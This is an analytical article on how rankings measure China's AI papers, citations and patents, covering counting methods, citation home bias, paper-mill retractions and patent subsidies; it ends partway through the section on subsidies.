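# Chinese AI papers and patents: how many there are and what they are worth

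## How much AI research does China publish, and how do the rankings count it?

China publishes more research papers on artificial intelligence (AI) than any other country, and also leads in citations to those papers and in AI patents. Some analysts treat this lead as an early sign of technological power. Others reply that fraudulent papers, subsidised patents and Chinese researchers citing one another inflate the totals, and that even accurate totals would be a poor guide to who can build the best AI systems.

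No authority keeps a register of AI papers, so the compilers of each ranking choose a database, decide which of its papers concern AI, and decide how to divide credit for a paper whose authors work in several countries. Depending on those choices, China's share of the world's AI papers in 2024 ranges from 18 percent to about 40 percent. China ranks first at both ends of that range.

### Credit for papers and patents

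A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier paper. Citation counts are a rough measure of influence. They grow with time, so comparisons are fair only between papers of about the same age.

Rankings can use full or fractional counting to credit papers with authors in more than one country. Suppose a paper has two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university. Full counting gives one credit to each country with at least one author, so the United States and China get one each. Fractional counting divides a single credit between the countries in proportion to their authors or addresses, so the United States gets two-thirds and China gets one-third. Full counting favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners, because each country gets a whole credit for a shared paper.

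In patent statistics, a grant is a patent office's approval of an application, which gives the owner enforceable rights. A patent family is the set of all patent documents that cover one invention. A company that obtains patents on the same invention in China, Japan and the United States has three grants and one family.

### Shares of papers and citations

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical report from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from roughly 102,000 in 2013. The records come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, authors and institutions. To pick out the AI papers, the Stanford team runs an automatic classifier over data such as titles and abstracts and compares them with a map of 15,000 computer-science topics. The classifier looks first for exact matches with a topic,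 then for wording of related meaning, and finally removes outliers and adds broader topic labels.

The index covers only English-language work, so it misses anything Chinese researchers publish in Chinese. It also covers only papers that OpenAlex classifies as computer science, which leaves out, for example, a sociology paper that uses machine learning.

The AI Index uses full counting. On that basis, China had 17.8 percent of AI papers in 2024, Europe 11.1 percent and the United States 7.3 percent. China's lead in citations was smaller, with 20.6 percent against 19.5 percent for Europe and 12.6 percent for the United States.

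The country is unknown for 39.3 percent of the 2024 papers, which distorts each country's share. OpenAlex assigns a paper to a country by its authors' institutions, which it reads from the paper or infers from an author's other recent work. If it can do neither, it lists the country as unknown. The share with no known country was 20.7 percent for 2023 papers, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Stanford HAI says the increase probably came from a change in the coverage of the underlying records. The increase lowered every country's published share, so the table recalculates the shares for both years without the papers whose country is unknown.

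| | 2023, as published | 2023, without unknowns | 2024, as published | 2024, without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 29.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 28.4% | 17.1% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | – | 39.3% | – |

China's apparent fall of more than five percentage points disappears, and the American share rises slightly instead of falling.

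The recalculation holds only if the papers of unknown origin come from the same mix of countries as the rest, and there is some reason to doubt that. In the 2023 data, they made up 20.7 percent of all papers but drew just 7.5 percent of the citations, so they are not typical. The records also changed in other ways between the two editions. The share of Chinese AI papers from academic institutions dropped from 84.5 percent to 54.7 percent in a single year, which is far too fast to reflect a real change in who does the research. Year-on-year changes in the AI Index are therefore not very reliable at present. China's first place is more certain, because Europe could overtake it in 2024 only if Europe's share of the unknown papers exceeded China's by 17 percentage points. Among papers of known origin, China is 11 points ahead.

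Papers of unknown origin also affect comparisons of citations. In the published 2024 figures, China's share of citations is higher than its share of papers, which suggests that the average Chinese paper is cited more than the overall average. The 2023 data allow papers of unknown origin to be excluded from both counts. With that correction, China had 29.2 percent of papers and 24.4 percent of citations, while the United States had 11.6 percent of papers and 14.1 percent of citations. Chinese papers were therefore cited less on average than others of known origin, even before allowing for home bias, the excess of citations that a country's papers receive from its own researchers.

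In the 2026 edition, China accounts for 17.8 percent of AI papers and 74.2 percent of AI patent grants. Some press reports on that edition instead give 23.2 percent and 69.7 percent, which are the 2025 edition's figures for 2023.

### The most-cited papers

The AI Index also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, which are a better guide than averages over a quarter of a million papers to the work that other researchers build on most. Institutions in the United States had authors on 64 of the 100 in 2021, 58 in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 46 in 2024. Chinese institutions had authors on 33 in 2021, 34 in both 2022 and 2023, and 41 in 2024. Full counting applies here too, so a paper by a joint Chinese and American team counts once for each country, and the national totals add up to more than 100.

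The list counts Hong Kong separately from mainland China, with 15 papers in 2024. Some of these may have mainland co-authors and already be included in the mainland's 41, so the combined total is between 41 and 56. If at least six of Hong Kong's papers had no mainland author, China and Hong Kong together would be ahead of the United States.

Part of the American decline may come from companies that have stopped publishing their best work. Industry produced 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, and Stanford HAI noted in its 2025 edition that many industrial laboratories were publishing less often or disclosing fewer details. Companies write a larger share of AI papers in the United States than in China, so this change probably lowers the American total more. The latest lists are also provisional, because citations to recent papers are still accumulating.

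The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, uses a sample much larger than one hundred papers in its Critical Technology Tracker, which covers AI alongside fields such as batteries, vaccines and aircraft engines. The US State Department and the Special Competitive Studies Project funded the first edition, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023). ASPI uses the results to argue that Western governments should spend more on research, but its method is public and fairly simple.

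ASPI (2024) takes journal and conference papers on each technology from the Web of Science, a database often used to study research. It removes book reviews, letters and retracted papers, then keeps the high-impact papers, the 10 percent most cited in the field among papers from the same year. It splits the credit for each paper, so each of five authors receives 20 percent, and an author with two institutions passes 10 percent to each. The country with the most credit over the latest five years leads the technology, and each annual update moves that window forward by a year.

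| Update | Years of papers | Technologies in which China leads | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2018–2022 | 37 of 44 | 84% |
| 2024 | 2019–2023 | 57 of 64 | 89% |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| 2026 | 2021–2025 | 69 of 74 | 93% |

Much of the rise from 37 to 69 comes from the longer list. On a constant list of 64 technologies, the number China led rose from 52 to 57 in one year, according to Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024), in *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker*. China's larger gain came earlier, since in papers from 2003 to 2007 it led in only three of the same 64 technologies and the United States led in 60.

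Several of the recent changes are in AI and the hardware it runs on. In 2023 the United States still led in high-performance computing and in the design and fabrication of advanced chips, but China took the lead in both in the 2024 update. By then China was far ahead in machine learning, the technique of training programs on data, with 36.5 percent of the field's high-impact papers from 2019 to 2023 against 15.4 percent for the United States, according to *Could've seen it coming*, an article in The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. The United States still led narrowly in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, with 24.8 percent to China's 24.1 percent. The tracker added generative AI and computer vision in December 2025, with China well ahead in both, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). China took the lead in natural language processing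 in the 2026 update, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*.

A five-year total shows such changes late. Wong Leung and colleagues found that China had matched the annual American output of high-impact papers on natural language processing by 2021. But the older papers, in which the United States was stronger, took years to drop out of the window. A longer window would have delayed the change further. Over the whole period from 2003 to 2023, the United States was still ahead in both natural language processing and chip design. When the margin is under one percentage point, as it was here, the order of the top two countries matters less than the fact that they are level. ASPI also calculates each country's H-index, the largest number *h* for which the country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each, and regards a race as too close to call if the two measures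 put different countries first.

ASPI also rates each technology for "monopoly risk". A high rating requires the leading country to have at least three times the high-impact output of its nearest rival and at least eight of the world's ten leading institutions in the field. A medium rating requires at least twice the output and five of the institutions. A technology that misses either condition for medium is rated low. In machine learning, China's 36.5 percent share of high-impact output for 2019 to 2023 was 2.4 times the American share, too little for a high rating, even though the five leading institutions were all Chinese. In the 2026 update, machine learning and advanced data analytics both reached the high level, bringing the number of AI technologies rated high to four. Across all fields, 41 of 74 technologies were rated high.

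Whether a country meets the condition on institutions depends on how ASPI defines an institution. It counts the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than 100 institutes, as one institution, but in 2024 it split the University of California into its separate campuses. "Monopoly" is also a strong word for a lead in published papers, which researchers anywhere can read and use. ASPI is concerned with the expertise behind the papers, and The Strategist states that the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research effort, not its current level in a technology. Any claim that this effort will lead to future dominance is a forecast, which the rating does not test.

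### Papers in selected journals

The Nature Index, from the publisher Springer Nature, selects papers by journal instead of by citations. Until 2026 it covered 145 leading natural-science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, according to the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank. Its main measure, Share, is a form of fractional counting that divides one point per paper among the authors and their institutions. Springer Nature's press release *Data released in this year's independent Nature Index Research Leaders tables* (2025) puts China's Share for 2024 at 32,122, up 17 percent from the year before.

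That figure covers all the sciences in the index. The 2026 tables do too. They use papers from 2025 and show Chinese output up another 22.4 percent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026). China came first in five of the seven subject areas, none of which is AI, and the United States came first in health sciences and social sciences. The compilers had just added applied-science and social-science journals and introduced a new way of classifying articles, a change that Research Information's *China extends lead in Nature Index global research rankings* (2026) calls the index's most significant since its launch in 2014. A country's Share in the new tables is therefore not directly comparable with its Share in the old ones.

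Selected journals give a limited view of AI research because researchers publish much of their work at conferences or post it online as preprints, before any journal has reviewed it. Of the 258,000 AI publications for 2024 in the AI Index, about 62,000 appeared at conferences and slightly more in preprint collections.

Ling's *China is churning out AI research but 'decoupled' from global networks* reports that six of the ten leading "rising institutions" in AI research between 2019 and 2023 were Chinese, according to a 2024 Nature Index supplement on AI. A fuller text of the article, on the University of Marburg's website, still describes the United States as the leading AI research nation. Both can be true because a list of rising institutions ranks growth, and an institution can grow quickly from a low base. Headlines about China's first place in the Nature Index generally refer to the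 tables for all sciences, so they don't contradict the supplement's findings on AI.

### What counts as an AI paper

Rankings disagree in good part because they define AI research differently. A white paper by two Shanghai institutions and Nature Research Intelligence, a unit of Springer Nature, attributes 273,900 AI publications to China in 2024, or 29 percent of the world total, according to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025). That implies about 940,000 publications worldwide, and China's count alone is higher than the AI Index's count for the whole world. China's share is nonetheless almost the same as in the AI Index once the unknowns are excluded. This is some evidence that excluding them is sound, though two such different collections could also agree by chance.

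At the other extreme is a study by Daniel Hook, chief executive of Digital Science, the company behind the research database Dimensions. Ellis (2025) summarises it for the company in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. Hook counted just under 10,000 AI publications in 2000 and about 60,000 in 2024, less than a quarter of the AI Index's total. He says China's output in 2024 matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, though his figures put China ahead, with 23,695 papers to their 19,180. China published around 40 percent of the AI papers he counted and received more than 40 percent of the world's citations to AI research.

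China's share is thus largest in the smallest of the three collections. This suggests that China does not lead merely because compilers count loosely related papers as AI, since a stricter selection should in that case reduce its lead. The comparison is not conclusive, because the collections differ in their databases as well as their definitions.

Hook's results on collaboration are consistent with the Nature Index supplement. Ellis reports that China is the most frequent foreign partner in AI research for the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, while Ling reports that Chinese AI research is relatively "decoupled" from international networks. Both can be true because China has so many researchers that it can be the main partner of all three while most of its own papers have only domestic authors. Hook also found that China relies less on collaboration than the other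 three do. Full counting gives extra credit to countries that collaborate a lot, so a switch to fractional counting should raise China's share in the AI Index.

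## Are Chinese papers and citations inflated?

Full and fractional counting both give every citation the same weight, whether it comes from a foreign laboratory or a colleague at the same institution. They also include fraudulent papers until the publisher retracts them. Both weaknesses could inflate China's figures. Researchers have measured them, but mostly for science as a whole and only occasionally for AI.

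### Citations from home

*Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of China's home bias in citations. It uses fractional counting and covers 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021, along with 202 million citations to them.

A large country receives many citations from home even if its researchers have no preference for local work, because many of the world's potential citers live there. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance for size:

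home bias = (citations from home ÷ all citations received) − (the country's papers ÷ the world's papers)

Chinese researchers supplied 57.2 percent of the citations to Chinese articles. The expected share, given China's size, is about 14.9 percent, so China's home bias (the difference between the two) is 42.3 percentage points. India and Iran have the next largest biases, at 23.2 points each, and the United States has a bias of 15.9 points. China's bias was the largest of any country in 18 of 20 scientific fields, including computer science, and neither distance nor language explains it.

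Qiu and colleagues correct the rankings by reducing each country's home citations to the expected number and leaving its foreign citations unchanged. This is the same as multiplying the country's total by one minus its home bias. China's total falls from 16.9 million citations to about 9.8 million (16.9 × (1 − 0.423)), and China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

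That ranking is a poor guide to China's present position because it pools 22 years of papers. China's share of the articles in these journals rose from 1.1 percent in 2000 to 25.8 percent in 2021, and in computer science from 2.4 to 42.5 percent. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations, and they date from years when China published little. The home bias, however, rose steadily from 28.5 points for papers published in 2000, so it also affects more recent papers.

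The study is also a poor fit for AI, because under 2 percent of its articles are in computer science and it leaves out conference papers, which include much of the leading AI work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined the most-cited 5 percent of AI papers from 2010 to 2019 and found that the Chinese ones received 65 percent of their citations from within China and 35 percent from outside. CSET did not adjust for the size of China's research output. If Chinese researchers wrote 20 to 30 percent of the citing papers, a plausible range for those years, the home bias was 35 to 45 percentage points, much the same as for science as a whole.

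It is therefore reasonable to try the correction on the AI Index's 2023 data, in which China had 24.4 percent of citations and the United States 14.1 percent, excluding papers of unknown origin. Multiplying each figure by one minus the country's all-science home bias gives China 14.1 percent and the United States 11.9 percent, which reduces China's lead from ten points to about two. China's home bias would have to be about 51 points to eliminate the lead, which means that Chinese researchers would have to supply about 80 percent of all citations to Chinese AI papers.

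Citations from a paper's own country also help it reach the most-cited 10 percent, the group that ASPI's tracker counts. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy found that Chinese scholars made 62 percent of the citations to China's papers in that group from 2020 to 2022, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese researchers more likely to cite each other compared with global peers* (2024). *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) also puts China ahead in high-impact AI papers, but cautions that this does not establish higher quality, because such measures depend on the size and citing habits of each research community.

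Conference acceptances avoid this problem because reviewers choose the papers before many people can cite them. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent. China's rise was therefore real, but in 2019 it was still well behind the United States on this measure, even though it had drawn level in highly cited papers. Home citations probably explain part of the difference, but Chinese researchers may also have sent more of their good work elsewhere.

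### Padding or neglect?

A large home bias does not necessarily mean that Chinese researchers pad their reference lists. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some Chinese scholars may cite powerful academics who influence grants and promotions, but they do not test what causes the bias.

Qiu and colleagues checked whether home citations are on topic, using 955,029 citations to papers by 751 leading chemists outside the United States. An algorithm compared keywords, titles and abstracts to judge whether the citing and cited papers shared a subject. In countries with little home bias, home citations were clearly more likely than foreign ones to share the subject. At China's level of home bias, that advantage was about half as large. In a separate estimate for each country, China's advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates suggest that Chinese home citations are about as relevant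 as foreign ones, and lack the extra relevance that home citations have elsewhere. They don't support Qiu and colleagues' stronger claim that home citations in countries with China's level of home bias are less related than foreign ones.

Chinese papers also get a larger share of their citations from within China because foreign researchers cite them less. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) compared papers by leading Chinese chemists with papers of similar quality by leading chemists in other countries. American researchers cited the Chinese papers 28 percent less. The gap was half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States. Researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China faced no such gap, which is evidence against ethnic hostility as the cause.

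If every foreign country undercites Chinese work by 28 percent in every field, restoring the missing citations would lower China's home share from 57 to about 49 percent, and its home bias from 42 to about 34 points. Undercitation on that scale would explain about a fifth of the bias.

Other evidence suggests that the neglect extends beyond chemistry. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) modelled citations among 39 million papers from 2000 to 2022, adjusting for distance and each city's research output. Researchers in both China and the United States strongly favoured domestic work. Chinese papers also showed a clear tendency to cite American research, but American papers showed almost no such tendency towards Chinese research.

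The pattern appears in AI as well. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) studied papers from 2012 to 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Chinese papers made up 34 percent of the sample but received only 9 percent of the citations in American papers. Chinese work received 21 percent of the citations in Chinese papers, while American work received 41 percent of those in American papers. The last two percentages describe the citations researchers make, so they are not comparable with Qiu and colleagues' figures for the citations a country receives. The sample is also small, because only 1,792 of the original 9,460 papers remained after the study dropped company laboratories, international teams and papers with missing author details.

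In *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) dispute that China's home bias is exceptional. Two of them work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a research project for China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) helped to fund the study. They built a network of about 45 million papers from 1980 to 2025, then shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's date, number of references and number of citations. The ratio of China's actual home share to its share in the shuffled network is fairly low among five major countries and has been falling.

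The two studies agree that more than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China. They disagree largely because one subtracts the expected share and the other divides by it. Qiu and colleagues' figures allow both calculations.

| | Home share | Expected share | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |
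| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 |

China has the largest difference, but India and Iran have higher ratios. The highest possible ratio falls as a country's share of the world's papers grows, from ten for a country with a tenth of the papers to four for one with a quarter. Part of the fall in China's ratio may therefore be due to its growing share. The difference is the better measure for correcting a citation total because it gives the fraction of the total that exceeds the expected level.

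Deng and colleagues point out that researchers in a country that leads a field have good reason to cite work from their own country, since much of the best work is done there, but their method doesn't adjust for this. Qiu and colleagues adjust for it only partly, because the fields they use are as broad as computer science.

Deng and colleagues also measured how disruptive papers are. They count a paper as disruptive when later work cites it without citing its references, a sign that it has replaced them. Chinese papers have been catching up with Western ones on this measure since 2000, although later work still replaces Chinese papers more readily. However, the measure relies on the same citations, including those from within China.

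### Paper mills and retractions

A paper mill is a business that sells fabricated or low-quality manuscripts, or places in their author lists, to researchers who need publications. Some mills disguise copied text with paraphrasing software, which produces "tortured phrases" such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". The mill or its customer submits the manuscript, and accomplices among the reviewers or editors may help it through peer review. The mill can also raise the citation counts of other customers' papers by citing them in the manuscript where they are irrelevant.

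Some brokers approach editors directly. Retraction Watch's *University vice chancellor’s work crawling with ‘tortured phrases’* describes emails in which one agency in Nanjing offered journal editors an "expedited processing fee" starting at $500. Retraction Watch is a news site that also built the main public database of retractions, the formal notices journals use to withdraw papers.

The publisher Hindawi was the largest known victim of paper mills. After Wiley bought it, investigations uncovered paper-mill work on a large scale, and mass retractions followed in 2022 and 2023. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counts 11,486 Hindawi retractions, about 3 percent of everything it published. Nine in ten of the retraction notices mention that a third party was involved. Authors at Chinese institutions appear on 86.6 percent of the retracted papers, though they contributed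 to only 28.2 percent of Hindawi's output.

Oppenlaender analysed 46,087 retractions across all ten publishers from 1997 to early 2026. Chinese institutions appear on 64.8 percent of the retracted papers, compared with 16.5 percent of the publishers' output. Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds* reports just over 52 percent, which is China's share of all country affiliations on the retracted papers. This share is lower because a paper with authors in three countries adds three affiliations to the total.

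The table uses Oppenlaender's counts to calculate separate retraction rates for papers with and without Chinese authors.

| Publisher | China's share of papers | China's share of retractions | Retraction rate, Chinese authors | Retraction rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 28.2% | 86.6% | 9.8% | 0.60% |
| IEEE | 25.9% | 91.6% | 0.63% | 0.02% |
| ACM | 16.9% | 97.2% | 0.33% | 0.002% |
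| Springer Nature | 15.5% | 43.8% | 0.27% | 0.06% |
| Elsevier | 17.8% | 33.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| All ten publishers | 16.5% | 64.8% | 0.42% | 0.05% |

Publishers have retracted about one in 240 papers with Chinese authors, roughly nine times the rate for other papers. But Hindawi and IEEE account for nearly two-thirds of these retractions, and a Chinese paper at Hindawi was more than 100 times as likely to be retracted as one at Elsevier.

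IEEE and ACM matter most for AI because these professional societies publish many computer-science conferences. They also show how much retractions depend on a publisher's willingness to look for bad papers. IEEE announced an active search in 2019 and has retracted more than 10,000 papers, nearly all from conferences. Most of its notices give little or no explanation. ACM, which describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", has retracted 354. Of these, 347 came in a single quarter of 2021, when it withdrew the proceedings of two conferences over compromised peer review. Oppenlaender doubts that ACM has less misconduct, since the two societies draw on overlapping groups of authors, and thinks ACM's policy is the more likely explanation.

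The largest known set of retractions from a single journal also involved AI research. *A new journal record* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that Sage retracted 1,561 papers in three batches from the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems*, which it had recently acquired. The journal covers fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with degrees of truth, and related techniques. Sage cited signs such as tortured phrases, irrelevant citations and collusion between authors and reviewers. Most authors in the last batch were from India and China. *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that Sage withdrew 43 more papers in July 2026, some of them from a conference in Türkiye.

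In its notice for the last batch, Sage listed five warning signs and said each paper showed at least one, but didn't specify which. A professor in Istanbul, who had the most papers in that batch, told Retraction Watch that Sage had no evidence against his work. So a mass retraction is good evidence that a journal's checks failed, but weaker evidence that any particular paper is fake.

### Incentives and reforms

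People buy papers from paper mills because their careers depend on publishing. Chinese universities long paid cash bonuses for papers in international journals, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars for one in *Nature* or *Science*, and counted papers when deciding on promotions. Hospitals often required papers from doctors who had little time for research. Oppenlaender cites reports that even elite Chinese researchers have felt compelled to commit misconduct.

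In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to rely less on paper counts when judging staff. After the Hindawi retractions, the education ministry ordered universities to list their recent retractions and investigate them. China's supreme court has also called for punishing companies that sell fake papers.

Paper mills kept operating after the 2020 reform. Half of Hindawi's retractions came within 16 months of publication, and its retractions peaked in 2022 and 2023, so most of the withdrawn papers probably appeared after the reform. About half of the last batch from the fuzzy-systems journal dates from 2023 and 2024. The Nanjing agency made its offers to editors only months after the supreme court's statement. None of this shows whether there would have been more fraud without the reforms. Retractions would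 also be slow to reflect any improvement, because at most of the ten publishers a typical one comes between one and three years after publication.

### How much fraud would change the ranking?

The AI Index counts roughly 46,000 Chinese AI papers for 2024 and 19,000 American ones. Even if every American paper were sound, about 59 percent of the Chinese papers would have to be worthless to bring China's total down to the American level. Leaving out papers of unknown origin doesn't change that proportion. Even Hindawi retracted only a sixth of that proportion of its Chinese papers. At the average retraction rate for the ten publishers, the totals would be equal only if there were about 140 worthless Chinese papers for every one retracted.

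Retractions cannot rule that out, since they give only a minimum for the amount of fraud. Some researchers screen papers to find the rest. Oppenlaender cites a 2026 study that used machine learning to look for likely paper-mill products in cancer research and found a large increase, much of it in papers by Chinese authors. A rate from cancer research may not hold for AI, where fewer authors are doctors seeking promotion. A fraud rate would also miss honest but trivial papers, which add to the count in the same way.

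China's lead in citations is easier to overturn. After the correction for home bias, the lead would disappear if about 16 percent of the remaining citations to Chinese AI papers were spurious. The correction may already have removed many of the citations that paper mills plant in other Chinese papers, but those planted in papers from India, Iran or elsewhere would still count in full.

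## Does China's lead in AI patents reflect invention?

In the AI Index's data for 2024, China has about two and a half times as many AI papers as the United States but six times as many AI patent grants. A patent examiner must find an invention new, useful and not obvious, but does not judge whether it is important or whether anyone will use it. For about two decades, Chinese local governments also paid applicants to file patents, so the patent count could reflect invention, the payments or both.

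### Applications and grants

The main figures on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, come from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. Its *Patent Landscape Report* (2024) attributes more than 38,000 patent families published from 2014 to 2023 to inventors in China, and about 6,300 to inventors in the United States. WIPO assigns families to countries by their inventors' addresses, or by the country of the first application if there is no address. A family with inventors in two countries counts once for each, as in full counting.

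WIPO counts a patent family when its first document is published and does not check its legal status, so the total includes pending and failed applications as well as grants. It leaves out utility models, a weaker form of protection that China grants without full examination. Most offices publish applications 18 months after filing, but China's tends to publish sooner, which slightly raises China's count for the latest years. WIPO used an automatic classifier to find generative AI patents, and in a sample check, about a fifth of those it had selected were about something else.

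Only about 1,300 of these families clearly involved large language models, the technology behind chatbots. About 9,700 involved generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other to produce realistic images. China had 992 of the language-model families and the United States had 150, about the same ratio as in the total. These figures are incomplete, because WIPO could match only about a quarter of all families to a type of model. Many of the others describe a use of generative AI rather than a type of model. The second-largest owner was Ping An, an insurance group that works on underwriting and risk assessment.

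WIPO also counted scientific papers on generative AI between 2010 and 2023, and found 12,453 from China and 12,036 from the United States. China had six times as many patents but only slightly more papers, which suggests that Chinese researchers and companies apply for patents much more readily than American ones.

WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) shows rapid growth since then. Inventors in China published over 43,000 patent families in 2024 and 2025, about 76 percent of the world total and more than in the previous ten years combined. Language models are now the largest category, with about 14,100 new families in 2025, compared with 5,245 for GANs.

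Stanford HAI's AI Index counts grants instead, and covers all of AI. In its count, China received 74.2 percent of the roughly 131,000 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States received 12.1 percent. The similarity to WIPO's 76 percent is partly a coincidence. Generative AI made up only 8.7 percent of the AI patent families published in 2025, and because patents are usually granted years after filing, many of the 2024 grants are for inventions that predate ChatGPT.

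China's lead does not narrow when each invention is counted only once, by patent family. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026), a US government report, counts AI families with at least one granted patent. It attributes 7,600 of the 110,000 families from 2024, or 7 percent, to American inventors. It also defines AI differently from the AI Index.

The definition of AI can change the totals greatly. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained classifier to identify 651,630 AI patents granted by China's patent office from 2010 to 2023. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), which uses the AI Index's data, finds 220,463 for Chinese applicants in the same years. By Fang and colleagues' broader definition, China's annual total passed the American one only recently. However, they count patents by the country of the office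 that granted them, and American owners receive less than half of the US office's patents across all fields.

Fang and colleagues also find that AI now makes up a similar share of patents in both countries. *Owning the Intelligence* finds that China does not specialise in AI relative to its other patents. China's lead in AI patents therefore largely reflects its lead in patents overall.

### Patents outside China

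Foreign filings are one test of an invention's quality. Each additional country means more fees, so applicants tend to file abroad only for inventions they expect to be valuable. Of the 37,808 generative AI patent families published in 2025, only 3,297 (about 9 percent) were international, meaning they were published in two or more jurisdictions. WIPO attributes this partly to the large number of Chinese applicants, who file mostly at home.

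WIPO does not give a separate rate for China, but its totals put a rough upper limit on it. If China's share in 2025 was the same 76 percent as in 2024 and 2025 combined, it had about 28,700 families that year. Even if every international family were Chinese, China's rate would be about 11 percent. If half of them were Chinese, the rate would be about 6 percent for China and 18 percent for the rest of the world.

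The rate can be low even when the inventions are good. Applicants often file at home first and add other countries later, so some of the 2025 families will still become international. About 14 percent of families published in 2023, which have had two more years, are international. The rate also depends on where companies do business. A company that sells only in China has little reason to patent even a good invention in Germany.

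### Citations from later patents

Forward citations, the references to a patent in later patents, are a rough sign of influence. American patents receive 51.9 percent of all forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents receive 29.8 percent. Stanford HAI contrasts the American figure with the United States' 12.1 percent share of AI grants, but that share is for 2024 alone, while the citations are to patents granted over 15 years. In 2015 the United States had 42.8 percent of AI grants and China had less than 20 percent.

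Dividing each country's citations by its 2024 grants alone exaggerates the gap, making the average American patent appear to receive nearly 11 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Adding the 2024 grants to the totals in *Owning the Intelligence* gives about 318,000 Chinese patents and 96,000 American ones for the whole period, which reduces the ratio to a little under six. Even this ratio overstates the difference in quality, because the Chinese patents are newer on average.

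Stanford HAI reduces the effect of age by comparing patents the same number of years after publication. After ten years, about 44 percent of Chinese AI patents still have no citations, compared with 19 percent of American ones. But the figure is 42 percent for South Korea, 35 percent for Europe and 32 percent for Japan, so the United States is more of an exception than China.

American patents may do well on citation counts partly because US rules require applicants to disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, which produces long reference lists. Patents, like papers, also tend to cite work from their own country. Chinese citation records have been much thinner. In *Patent statistics*, a study of Chinese patent subsidies, Dang and Motohashi (2015) had to measure quality another way because the Chinese data contained no citations.

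To adjust for these differences, the National Science Board calculates what share of a country's AI patent families are among the 1 percent most cited, allowing for age, field and the length of the citing patents' reference lists. A score of 1 means that 1 percent of the country's families are in that group. The American score fell from 2.74 for 2010 to 1.73 for 2021, which still indicates more influence than average, while China's changed little.

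Sources disagree about which country draws more on the other's inventions. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI inventors rely more on recent American work than American inventors do on Chinese work. They also find that Americans cite Chinese patents more intensively outside the core areas of AI. Stanford HAI's result could come from the long reference lists in American filings, even if Chinese patents had little influence on American inventors.

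Fang and colleagues measured a patent's value by how the company's share price moved when news of the patent came out, rather than by citations. Investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in both China and the United States, which suggests that at least the AI patents of listed Chinese companies have some value. The average value was higher in the United States, but American companies also have larger stock-market values, so this does not show that their inventions were better.

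Ostertag (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, summarises a working paper in which Josh Lerner and colleagues judge patents by their text. They found that Chinese patents gained importance relative to American ones between 2006 and 2021 in almost all of the critical technologies they studied. This is the strongest evidence here that quality has risen along with quantity, although the summary gives no separate result for AI.

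### Subsidies and targets

Shanghai and other wealthy regions began to subsidise patents in 1999, and by 2007 programmes existed in 29 of 30 provinces, according to Dang and Motohashi. Some local governments paid the filing fee, and applicants kept the money even if the examiner rejected the application. Some paid for the examination. Others gave a reward once the office had granted the patent, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet (about $77 to $2,300 at 2021 exchange rates).

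Around 2010 the central government also set national targets for the number of patents and began to judge provincial governors partly by them. Local patent offices knew the targets in advance, and many created new incentives to meet them.

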